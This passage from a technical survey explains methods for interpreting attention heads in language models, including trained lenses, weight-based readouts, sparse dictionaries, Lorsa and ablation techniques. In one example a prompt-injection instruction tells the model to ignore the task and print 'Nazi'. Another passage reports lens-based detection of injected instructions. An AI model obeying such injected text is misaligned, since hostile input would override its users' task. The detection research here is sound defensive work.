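Most of these parameters are redundant. Like a linear probe, a lens could take the head's 64-entry result vector as input instead of the 768-entry head output without losing information. Each lens would then need only 50,257 × 64 parameters, or about 3.2 million, a twelfth as many. The total for GPT-2 Small would fall from 5.5 billion to about 463 million.

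### What the token lists showed

Sakarvadia and colleagues report that the lenses gave richer interpretations of head outputs than the unembedding matrix did, with head 10.11 as an example. They suggest that the unembedding matrix does worse because the model learned it for the final residual stream, so it may not suit vectors from inside the model.

Their other examples come from head 9.8. When the prompt asked the model to correct the grammar of "The apple are red", the head's top 50 tokens were mostly punctuation and common words such as "and", "a" and "in". After the researchers added an instruction to ignore everything else and print "Nazi", the list began with "German", "Holocaust" and "Naz". In another example, GPT-2 Small continued a sentence about the first Black president of the United States with "Ku Klux Klan", and the head's top 50 tokens included "Confederacy" and "Confederate".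 The researchers suggest that such lists could help detect malicious prompts or find the heads responsible for biased output.

The examples are weak evidence for either use. The malicious prompt contains the word "Nazi", so a head that attends to this word could produce the same list whether or not it helps the model follow the instruction. A fairer comparison would include a harmless prompt with the same word. The list for the ordinary prompt is also roughly what a lens would show if the head's output contained no useful information, because its best guess would then be the model's average prediction.

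The claim that the lists are richer has a similar weakness. The model's predictions usually fit the prompt, so a decoder trained to match them from a head's output will tend to list tokens that fit the prompt too. The unembedding matrix has no such training on the head's output. Sakarvadia and colleagues judged the difference by inspection and did not measure whether the lenses were causally faithful to the model. They planned to measure this with the causal test from the tuned lens paper and called it an essential step.

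### A perfect decoder can get the sign wrong

A decoder trained to predict the model's output from a head's vector learns which outputs tend to occur with that vector, which can differ from what the vector adds to the output. The example is again a model that chooses between "+" and "−", with the final normalisation left out for simplicity. On half of its inputs, the other components favour "−" by 3, and head S writes a vector that favours "+" by 1. On the other half, "+" and "−" are swapped.

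| Other components, "−" minus "+" | Head S writes | Head S contributes | Model's logit difference | Best trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | (0.5, −0.5) | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| −3 | (−0.5, 0.5) | +1 | −2 | −2 |

The best decoder multiplies the head's vector by −2. It matches the model's prediction on every input, so its KL divergence is zero, but it gets the sign of the head's effect wrong in both rows. In the first row, it gives "−" a probability of 88%, which suggests that head S supports "−". However, removing the head would raise the model's probability for "−" from 88% to 95%.

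Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, which suppresses tokens that earlier components already predict, could well produce this error. The model often outputs those tokens anyway, so a lens could learn to treat a vector pointing away from "Mary" as a sign that the model will output "Mary", and rank the name first. Direct logit attribution would give the name a negative score.

A head's vector can also predict the output without affecting it. For example, the vector may contain a record of an open bracket that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. If other heads also detect the bracket and make the model more likely to close it, a decoder trained on this head's vector will list a closing bracket.

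The same problem follows from the training objective. If the model's prediction comes first in the KL divergence, which is the more common order, the best possible decoder for a vector $a$ gives

$$q^{*}_t(a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_t \mid a\,],$$

the average probability that the model assigns to token $t$ on all the texts where the head writes $a$. Attention Lens uses the opposite order, so it averages log probabilities and then rescales them to sum to one. In both cases the decoder answers the question "What does the model usually predict when this head writes this vector?" The head's own effect on the prediction doesn't appear in the objective.

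Sakarvadia and colleagues themselves questioned the objective. They think attention layers mainly retrieve information, so lenses should be trained to relate a head's output to the model's input. In their experiments, they relate it to the model's prediction instead, and they call the choice of objective an open problem. An objective based on the input would avoid rewarding the lens for anticipating later layers. But it would show which words a head uses information from, which aren't necessarily the words it promotes as predictions.

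*Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024), a master's thesis that includes the same work, treats lenses as a kind of probe. It recommends using probes to guide a change to the model's activations, then checking whether the output changes as expected.

Another option is to train on the attention block's output. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A separate encoder for each head turns its result vector into a long list of features, most of them inactive, and a shared decoder reconstructs the attention block's output from these features. The target excludes later layers, so the features can't learn to predict what those layers compute. However, the decoder reconstructs the heads' combined output, so a feature from one head could still represent what another head usually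 writes at the same time. The features also have no built-in connection to words, so someone has to interpret each one.

### Low-rank decoders

LoRA Lens, which Pettyjohn (2025), in *Table manners at scale*, developed to make Attention Lens practical for larger models, keeps the unembedding matrix fixed and learns a small correction to it for each head:

$$L^{l,h} = W_U + B^{l,h}A^{l,h}.$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and one column per entry in the stream, while $B$ has one row per token in the vocabulary and $r$ columns. The product $BA$ has rank at most $r$, so the lens's output depends on at most $r$ independent directions in the head's output. At rank 8, for example, a lens for one head of Llama 3 8B would have about 1.1 million parameters instead of 525 million. Pettyjohn reports that LoRA Lens keeps the interpretive abilities of Attention Lens while using far fewer computing resources.

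Restricting the correction to low rank may lose very little. A head in Llama 3 8B computes its output from 128 numbers, so a correction of rank 128 can reproduce the readings of any full lens for that head. The scores are $W_U a + BAa$, so an analyst can also separate the head's direct contribution (the first term, apart from the missing final normalisation) from the learned correction (the second term). If a token reaches the top of the list only because of the second term, the head doesn't directly promote it.

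OmniLens, the method of Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, has the same form as the tuned lens, except that its matrix is the identity plus a low-rank correction. For an activation $x$, the reading is

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\Big(W_U\operatorname{norm}\big((I + \tfrac{\alpha}{r}BA)\,x + b\big)\Big).$$

The matrix $A$ is now $r \times d$ and $B$ is $d \times r$, so neither grows with the vocabulary. The scale $\alpha$ is fixed, and $b$ is a trained bias. Both $B$ and $b$ start at zero, so an untrained lens is the same as the logit lens. The same design works for any activation as wide as the residual stream, including the outputs of attention blocks and MLPs.

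Pettyjohn and colleagues tested how large the rank needs to be by training lenses at several ranks on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small and comparing them with a tuned lens that used full matrices. The table shows averages over the twelve layers.

| Translator | Weights compared with a full matrix | KL divergence from the model's prediction | Same top token as the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
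| Rank 8 | 2.1% | 0.799 | 57.0% |
| Rank 64 | 16.7% | 0.600 | 70.3% |
| Rank 384 | 100% | 0.539 | 79.3% |
| Full matrix | 100% | 0.543 | 100% |

The default rank is 64 because higher ranks brought only small improvements. The full matrix does not have a low rank. Cutting a trained full matrix down to rank 64 raised its divergence in the final layer by 54%, but a lens trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full matrix. Very different matrices can therefore predict the model's output about equally well.

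The rank-384 lens and the full matrix match the model equally well, but they disagree about the top token at about one position in five. The training objective therefore leaves the token list partly undetermined, which is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret it. An analyst can check for this by training two decoders from different random starting points and trusting only the tokens that both rank highly.

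Training also takes a lot of memory, because the KL divergence is computed over the whole vocabulary at every position. Pettyjohn and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this. The first compares only the tokens that the model considers most likely. The second treats those tokens exactly and estimates the contribution of the rest from a random sample, which gives the correct divergence on average. With 512 tokens per position, the first method saved more memory, but the second matched the model much better in the first four layers of GPT-2 Small, with a divergence of 1.06 compared with 1.63. They used the second method for most of their case studies.

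These reductions allowed them to train 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, with six in each of its 80 layers and one each for the embedding and the final normalisation. Together the lenses have 509 million parameters, whereas full matrices in the same places would have about 32 billion. Training took about 1,440 GPU-hours, roughly the same as Pettyjohn's earlier run for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small.

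They also ran the tuned lens paper's causal test, which Sakarvadia's group had planned to run on Attention Lens. Averaging out the directions that most affected a lens's reading changed the model's output about a hundred times as much as averaging out random directions. The logit lens, which needs no training, also passed the test, so the result supports using lenses in general more than it supports training them.

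None of the 482 lenses is specific to a single head. Pettyjohn and colleagues explain how to extend the method to single heads, but they did not evaluate decoders trained on single-head outputs. The original Attention Lens has no published results on models larger than GPT-2 Small.

### Finding toxic heads

Pettyjohn (2024) used Attention Lens to look for heads that contribute to toxic text. For each head, Pettyjohn decoded the output on 500 toxic prompts and averaged how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in a dictionary of toxic words. To intervene on a head, Pettyjohn combined the unembedding rows of its decoded toxic tokens into one vector and subtracted a multiple of this vector from the head's output. Measured toxicity fell by about 29.1%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by 5.2%.

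This shows that the decoded tokens were useful, but not that the head was their source. Each layer adds its heads' outputs to the residual stream, so subtracting a vector from one head's output has the same effect as subtracting it from any other head's in that layer. Removing toxic directions from the stream could reduce toxicity whether or not the chosen head had added them.

Pettyjohn also tried building the vector from the whole toxic dictionary, without a lens, and the model collapsed. That comparison favours the lens, but the two vectors differed in size as well as in how Pettyjohn chose the tokens. Pettyjohn reports in a conference poster that vectors built from more tokens damage the model more. A random set of toxic words, the same size as the decoded set, would have been a better control.

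The OmniLens paper repeated the search on larger models with 200 toxic prompts. It had no lenses for single heads, so it decoded each head's output with the lens for that layer's whole attention block. That lens was trained to decode the sum of all the heads' outputs. It also adds its bias to every input, so when a head's output vector is short, the token list may mostly reflect the bias.

In Llama 3 8B, the five highest-scoring of the 1,024 heads accounted for about 35% of the toxic tokens. Head 23.24 ranked first with each of three kinds of trained lens and each of three random starting points. The logit lens also ranked it first, so finding this head didn't require any training.

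The 35% figure depends heavily on the decoder. The top five heads' share was 20% with a lens trained only on the model's most likely tokens, and 16% with the logit lens. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the same kind of lens that gave 35% in the smaller model gave about 10%, and disabling the larger model's highest-scoring heads reduced toxicity no more than disabling random heads did.

Pettyjohn and colleagues then extended the search to six types of location in each layer, including the inputs and outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs. For each type, they subtracted a toxic direction where the lenses had detected the most toxicity, keeping the rise in perplexity within 10%. In Llama 3 8B, the ranking of the six types by detected toxicity had a correlation of −0.43 with their ranking by how much the intervention reduced toxicity. The lenses detected the least toxicity at MLP outputs,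 but intervening there gave the largest reduction, 34%. They detected a strong signal at MLP inputs, but subtracting the direction there made the model more toxic.

A correlation between two rankings of six items is very uncertain. Random rankings would give a correlation at least this far from zero about 40% of the time. So the study doesn't show that places ranked higher for detection generally rank lower for intervention. The MLP results still clearly show that intervention can work poorly where the signal is strong. The best places to intervene also varied between models. Changing the inputs to attention blocks worked best in GPT-2 Small but had almost no effect in Llama 3 8B.

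### When a learned decoder is worth its cost

Direct logit attribution is better than a trained decoder for finding out which tokens a head promotes. The Jacobian lens is better if the analyst wants to include the effects of later layers.

A learned decoder is more useful when correlation is enough, as in monitoring. A warning that a model is about to produce toxic text is valuable even if it comes from a head that has no influence on the text. Unlike a probe, the decoder needs no labelled examples, and once trained it can be used on any number of prompts.

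A trained decoder should still be compared with the logit lens, which needs no training. Pettyjohn and colleagues used both lenses on the residual stream to detect prompts containing an injected instruction. They measured the probability that an attacked prompt scores higher than a clean one. Averaged over ten tasks, this was 0.893 for their trained lens and 0.920 for the logit lens in Llama 3 8B. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the trained lens did better, with 0.889 compared to 0.862.

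The results for choosing heads are also mixed. The table shows how two interventions changed toxicity in Llama 3 8B for each lens used to select the heads. The first intervention set the outputs of the top 15 heads to zero. The second subtracted a toxic direction from the attention output of every layer that contained one of these heads.

| Lens used to choose heads | Top 15 heads set to zero | Toxic direction subtracted |
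|---|---|---|
| OmniLens, likely tokens plus a sample | −16.7% | −17.6% |
| OmniLens, likely tokens only | +0.4% | −27.8% |
| Tuned lens with full matrices | −0.8% | −23.3% |
| Logit lens | −7.3% | −17.7% |

The recommended version of OmniLens did best in the first test, but the other two trained lenses did worse than the logit lens. In the second test, the recommended version only matched the logit lens. Setting 15 random heads to zero raised toxicity by 5.2%. These figures come from single runs, and the researchers warn that differences of a few percentage points could be noise.

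Learned decoders may be most practical in models with small vocabularies. A head with 64 result entries and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens needs a decoder with only 64,000 parameters, which an ordinary computer can train quickly. An analyst can therefore also train a second decoder as a control, using head outputs paired with predictions from unrelated inputs. The control learns only the model's average predictions, so a token that ranks equally high in both decoders' lists is not evidence of what the head wrote.

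## When one head does several jobs

Analysts often summarise a head with a single label, such as "name mover". The label usually comes from a narrow set of prompts, and the head may behave differently on other text, as the copy-suppressing head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small does. Some heads do several unrelated jobs. Heads also seem to share some jobs, so no single head's readout describes those jobs well.

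### A head with three behaviours

HeadVis is a tool from Anthropic for browsing what a head attends to and writes across a broad sample of text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used it on Claude Haiku 3.5. One head they examined, already known from earlier work on how the model measures line width, attends from each newline to a previous newline.

On the broad sample, the same head also did two unrelated things. The model's tokeniser splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attended from the second piece to the first. It also attended between pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The three behaviours covered most of the examples the researchers saw.

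The three behaviours might really be one, because tokens that look different to a reader can still produce similar activations. To check, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In each of the three sets, the behaviours formed separate clusters. The researchers treat this as a source of hypotheses rather than a test, because the clusters could lie along directions that have no effect on attention.

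A correct label can also be incomplete. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although individual examples had suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999. The attention maps had not shown this limit.

Earlier work had described a second head as picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, yet none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to mention. Its activations formed one continuous cloud, and Luger and colleagues' tentative best guess is that this is a single broad behaviour, which would make the old label too narrow but splitting the head into several jobs a mistake too.

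An attention head can keep unrelated jobs separate more easily than an MLP neuron can. A neuron writes along one direction, so later components need input from other neurons to distinguish its meanings. A head can write each job's output in a different direction, so later components can distinguish the jobs from that head's output alone.

### One behaviour in several heads

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that in one layer of a language model, most heads seem at least weakly involved in attending to the previous token. One of these heads puts only about 60% of its attention there, which leaves the rest unexplained.

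Attention superposition occurs when one behaviour is spread over several heads that also do other things. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested for it in *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary 2025 report, using a multi-token transcoder, which is a model trained to imitate an attention layer using a large set of features. Each feature detects something at the source position, moves it with its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes one direction at the destination.

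The researchers then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The unrestricted version can do everything the restricted one can, so it would do at least as well if training succeeded. The evidence is therefore the size of the gap, which the researchers consider moderate evidence for superposition.

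They also found signs that behaviours extend across layers. A sparse dictionary (explained below) trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries. That could mean the layers share a job, but it would also happen if both carried copies of the same information, since one feature could then cover both copies.

### Reading the OV matrix as a table of tokens

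One way to avoid a biased sample of text is to use no text at all. If a head reads the embedding $e_s$ of token $s$ with full attention, it adds

$$M_{ts} = w_t\cdot W_O W_V\,e_s$$

to the logit of token $t$, leaving out normalisation and biases. The matrix $M$ lists this score for every pair of tokens, and an analyst can compute it from the weights without running the model.

Take a small head with the OV matrix

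$$W_O W_V=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\3&0\end{bmatrix},$$

in a model where the embeddings are (1, 0) for `x` and (0, 1) for `y`, and the unembedding rows are again (1, 0) for "+" and (0, 1) for "−". Its table is:

| Token read | Added to "+" | Added to "−" |
|---|---|---|
| `x` | 0 | 3 |
| `y` | 1 | 0 |

Someone who tested the head only on formulas in `x` would label it a "−" head. On `y` it promotes "+".

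A real table is far too large to read, with about 16 billion entries per head in Llama 3. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) therefore looked up known pairs. For a relation such as country to capital, a head's score is the share of pairs in which the capital is among the top tokens for the country, usually the top 10 (25 for most relations in Llama). They used 20 relations, grouped as algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic or translation.

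The scores agree fairly well with what heads write when the model runs. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations when a head read only from the word in question. It was often as high when the head could also read the surrounding text, but it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for mapping a word to its last letter. The table assumes full attention on a bare token, and some heads evidently behave differently in context.

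Removing heads gave stronger evidence. Setting the top country-to-capital heads to zero cut Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0% but barely changed its accuracy on control tasks. Removing random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. The heads for turning adjectives into comparatives were less specialised. Removing them cut accuracy on comparatives from 91% to 20% and on the control tasks from 92% to 63%.

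Of the heads that matched any relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL matched relations from more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. Larger models generally had a smaller share of such heads, although Llama-3.1 8B also had 11%. These figures depend on a lenient threshold, which counts a head as matching a relation if it gets at least 15% of the pairs right. They also depend on the list of relations, since a head whose second job isn't listed appears to have only one.

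To find jobs they hadn't listed, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens that each head's OV matrix amplifies most, collected the five highest-scoring outputs for each token, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. In a study with human judges, GPT-4o was right in 80% of cases about whether a pattern existed. Patterns were least common in the early layers, at 20% to 60% of heads, probably because the streams there don't yet resemble output tokens.

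Reading the table involves no reconstruction error, since nothing is fitted. But the table can't represent positions or phrases, and it leaves out the QK circuit, so it lists what a head could write without showing when it would. For example, it would be hard to recognise from such a table that the line-width head tends to attend between newlines.

The weights can also be read more coarsely. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, list the tokens whose unembedding vectors lie closest to the space a head can write in. This is useful for comparing heads, but closeness is measured as a length, which has no sign, so the list can't distinguish tokens the head promotes from tokens it suppresses, or the tokens of one job from those of another.

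### Splitting a head into directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks any matrix into a sum of simple parts. For an OV matrix,

$$W_O W_V=\sum_{k}\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Each part reads along one direction $v_k$ and writes along another, $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. (*From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which applies the method to CLIP, treats vectors as rows, so there the $u$ directions do the reading.) The head output splits in the same way:

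$$a_i=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k\sum_j A_{ij}\,(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

Direct logit attribution then works on each part separately, and the parts' contributions add up exactly to the head's total. The small head above has two parts, one for each of its jobs. The part of strength 3 turns `x` into "−", and the part of strength 1 turns `y` into "+".

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used SVD to look for the parts that matter for a task. They gave each part a mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few parts as possible. A small subset of the parts was enough for the Mary and John task, and the name movers in GPT-2 Small contained several overlapping subfunctions. Changing the strength of a single direction could shift the model between "he" and "she".

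These directions need not correspond to anything meaningful. If both parts of the small head had strength 3, the decomposition would not be unique. It could equally well return one direction that reads `x` and `y` together and another that reads their difference. The directions must also be perpendicular, even when the features a head responds to are not.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when a head's singular vectors should match features. They studied the QK matrix, so their results don't directly cover what a head writes. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and to attend whenever one feature was present in the query and another in the key. After training, the first left and right singular vectors lined up with those two features, which also became perpendicular to all the others.

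Their theorem covers a head with a single feature pair. If $x_1$ is the query feature, the first singular vector is proportional to

$$\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1,\qquad \Sigma_X=XX^{\top},$$

where the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur in the query. The match is exact when the features are spread evenly in all directions, because $\Sigma_X$ is then a multiple of the identity. If they crowd into some directions, the singular vector tilts away from the feature.

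Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers tested a consequence of the idea that singular vectors match features. If they do, a few of them should account for most of the attention score that a token pair gets above the average for other pairs. In the heads of Pythia-160M that handle the Mary and John task, one to four of the score's 64 parts were typically enough. This count can understate how many parts matter, because it stops once the largest parts reach the total, even if the remaining parts are large and cancel out. A separate measure of sparsity that avoids this problem improved during training, and the improvement disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random.

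The parts that contributed most were often among those with the smallest singular values. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) generates separate automatic labels for the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B, so one head can have several labels. But if Llama resembles Pythia in this respect, the directions that drive a particular behaviour may not be among the top three. Labelling every part would be a lot of work, because the OV matrices of GPT-2 Small alone have 144 × 64 = 9,216 parts.

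### Sparse dictionaries on attention outputs

SVD treats each head separately and gives it at most as many directions as it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has neither limit. It learns a dictionary of thousands of directions $d_k$ and approximates the output $o$ of a whole attention block by a few of them:

$$o\approx\sum_k f_k\,d_k,\qquad f_k=\operatorname{ReLU}(e_k\cdot o+b_k).$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most of the $f_k$ at zero, so that each direction may represent a single feature. Because $o$ is a sum over heads and source positions, the product $e_k\cdot o$ is too. An analyst can see from its terms which heads produced a feature on a given input and which positions they read it from.

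Jermyn and colleagues found these features broadly interpretable. One group handled induction, in which the model continues a sequence that has occurred before. Adding the features to their diagrams of the model's computation helped less than they had expected, because the features often resembled ones already in the diagrams. The features also don't explain why a head attended where it did, since the dictionary takes only the result of that attention as input.

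### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), from He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, learns new attention patterns as well. It replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads. Each computes a single number from the positions it reads,

$$z_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_v\cdot x_j),$$

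and writes $z_i w_o$, so its output always lies along one direction. At each token, Lorsa keeps only the heads with the largest values of $z_i$. Training minimises the squared difference between Lorsa's output and the original layer's.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active at each token | 64 | 128 |
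| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Some Lorsa heads are narrow versions of known ones, such as a head that does induction only for the word "you", while others are new. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three Lorsa heads bring information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 fits all three. Three more heads single out 62 in the same way. The last position therefore receives enough information to identify both numbers, but this doesn't show that later layers combine it by elimination.

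To compare Lorsa with SAEs, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write an explanation for each head or feature and then predict its behaviour on other text. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

Lorsa can also help show how many original heads share a behaviour. He et al. estimated how many original heads are needed to account for 90% of each Lorsa head's output. In Pythia-160M, about half of the Lorsa heads needed one original head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. The "you" head, for instance, is split almost equally between two original heads. (The paper's main text gives 25% as the share of Lorsa heads spread over several original heads, which doesn't match this more detailed count.)

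However, both of those original heads do induction, so an analyst could have understood either one alone. Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. They say they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

#### What the replacement costs

In He and colleagues' tests, Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the attention output unexplained. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which uses Lorsa on a chess model, reports explained variance above 60% in every layer, with lower values in the middle layers. The unexplained part isn't necessarily noise. On the same layer, Lorsa and SAEs tend to make errors on the same tokens and in similar directions, so both may have missed something even when they agree.

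The replacement may also compute the same output differently from the original model. When He and colleagues fixed Lorsa's QK circuits to those of the original model, the unexplained variance rose from 11.3% to 12.4%. They conclude that Lorsa learns something the original circuits don't contain. This helps Lorsa match the output, but it weakens any claim that a Lorsa head's attention pattern shows why the original model attended where it did.

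Lorsa also leaves far more heads to label: Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 original heads, and its Lorsa version has about a million. Most of these are inactive, which wastes computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) proposes starting each group of Lorsa heads in the directions that one original head actively uses. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes features by rules about tokens. It argues that the usual labelling method, in which a person or a language model inspects the strongest examples, is subjective and often incomplete.

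Limiting each head to a one-dimensional output can also split a single job across several heads. Copying whatever word followed the current one earlier in the text is arguably one behaviour, but Lorsa has separate heads for copying last names, abbreviations and the fragment "ve". Luger and colleagues point out that SAEs and multi-token transcoders have the same limitation, since each of their features also writes along a single direction. Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier tried a replacement layer whose heads could have as many dimensions as they needed. They report that some of these heads were interpretable, but that they could not resolve the difficulties in training the layer.

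### Describing attention with a program

A short program can describe several behaviours at once, and it makes exact predictions, unlike a verbal label. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write programs that describe attention patterns. For each head, they recorded attention maps on simple children's stories, summarised the largest weights in a prompt, and asked the language model for a Python function that would predict the map from the text alone. The language model then revised the function once after seeing where its predictions were best and worst.

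They scored the predicted map $\hat A$ by its overlap with the real one:

$$\operatorname{IoU}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}.$$

A score of 1 means the maps are identical. The method produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, for about $150. When each head was matched with the best program in the whole library, the average score was 69% in GPT-2 (an appendix gives 61%) and 79% in Llama-3B. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was written for a different head, so many of the programs describe common patterns rather than anything particular to one head.

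Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads' attention patterns with those produced by the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. The models also kept most of their accuracy on question-answering tests with up to 30–40% of heads replaced, but deleting the same heads did about as little harm on those tests until roughly half of them were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first token and contribute little. The perplexity results are better evidence for the programs, because replacing heads raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level in GPT-2 and Llama-3B.

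Each replaced head keeps its own OV circuit, so the program describes only where the head reads. A program can score high and still greatly change what the head writes. Head A in the earlier example put 0.9 of its attention on position 1 and 0.1 on position 2. A program that puts all the attention on position 1 would score 82% on that row but reduce the head's contribution towards "−" from 1.50 to 0.10, because nearly all of that contribution came from position 2.

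## Testing a readout by changing the head

A readout of a head is a hypothesis about how the head affects the model's output, and an analyst can test it by intervening on the head. For example, in the Sudoku model of *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, direct logit attribution suggested that one head lowers the logits of digits already present in a particular box. Replacing the head's output with its average shifted the target logits by 0.937 and the control logits by only −0.108, which supported the readout. In other cases, the change is much smaller or larger than the readout predicts, often because the rest of the model responds to the intervention.

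### What to put in the head's place

The intervention replaces the head output $a$ with another vector $\tilde a$ and lets every later component compute as usual. Setting the output to zero is also a choice of $\tilde a$.

Zero ablation sets $\tilde a$ to zero. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace this method to Michel and colleagues, who tested BERT's 144 heads in 2019 and found that most contributed little. The method assumes that zeros can represent the head's absence, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every input, later components may depend on that vector.

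Mean ablation sets $\tilde a$ to the head's average output over a dataset. This keeps the part of the output that is common to all inputs and removes only what is specific to the current one. If all the prompts in the dataset have the same answer, the average may still contain that answer.

Activation patching takes $\tilde a$ from a run on another input, usually one that differs only in the property under study, such as the same sentence with different names. If the two inputs differ in other ways, the analyst can't tell which difference caused the effect. Resample ablation is a version of patching that draws the other input from a dataset, often at random. Its results vary with the draw, so they need to be averaged over many draws.

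In the example where the model chooses between "+" and "−", head A writes (0.5, 2.0). Suppose its average output is (0.5, 1.6), and it writes (1.5, 0.5) on a similar formula where "+" is correct. The table shows how each replacement changes the head's contribution before the final scaling.

| Replacement | Vector written | "−" minus "+" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 2.0) | +1.5 | |
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | −1.5 |
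| Dataset average | (0.5, 1.6) | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Value from the other formula | (1.5, 0.5) | −1.0 | −2.5 |

Mean ablation makes the head look unimportant because most of its push towards "−" is the same on every input. Patching gives the largest change because it also adds a push towards "+".

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when models learn to reason, uses zero ablation instead of mean ablation. With one version of mean ablation, removing a set of reasoning heads lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, and so did removing a set of heads from the base model. This is a weak reason to reject mean ablation, since the two sets may matter about equally. The paper treats a large effect under zero ablation only as evidence that performance depends on the heads when they are removed completely.

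The replacement value matters most when an analyst keeps a few components and replaces all the others. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of each other when used to remove the components that a lens had identified. Keeping only those components preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases with zero ablation, 5% with mean ablation and 3% with resample ablation. Zero ablation removes everything that opposes the prediction, so the target logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

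*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), by Heimersheim and Nanda, distinguishes two directions of patching. Noising copies an activation from the altered prompt into a run on the original, which tests whether the original activation was necessary. Denoising copies the original activation into a run on the altered prompt, which tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If either of two heads can supply the right name, noising one changes nothing because the other still supplies it, but denoising one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising either one destroys the answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

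Ablation and patching can therefore have their largest effects in different layers. In TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) found that the effect of ablating head 2 was largest in layer 0, while the effect of patching it was largest in layer 6. A plausible reason is that later layers depend on the early head's output for every input, even though that output contains little information about what distinguishes two inputs.

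The measure of success also affects the result. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, so a head can lower the model's confidence considerably without affecting accuracy. Probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend including at least one continuous measure, such as the logit difference or the log probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results can also depend on how the analyst alters the prompt, and gives tentative evidence that some methods put the model in states it doesn't normally reach.

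A coding mistake can matter more than any of these choices. Each head has its own entries in the concatenated result vector, but the output matrix mixes them. Code that zeroes the same positions after the output matrix removes part of every head's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a correct ablation with one from existing code that acted at the wrong point in the attention block. The correlation between the two sets of head effects was 0.057, and their top-five lists had no heads in common.

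### Direct and total effect

Let $D(a, m)$ be the logit difference when the head writes $a$ and the later components write $m$. If the later components would write $\tilde m$ after the replacement, then

$$\text{direct effect} = D(a,m)-D(\tilde a,m),\qquad \text{total effect} = D(a,m)-D(\tilde a,\tilde m).$$

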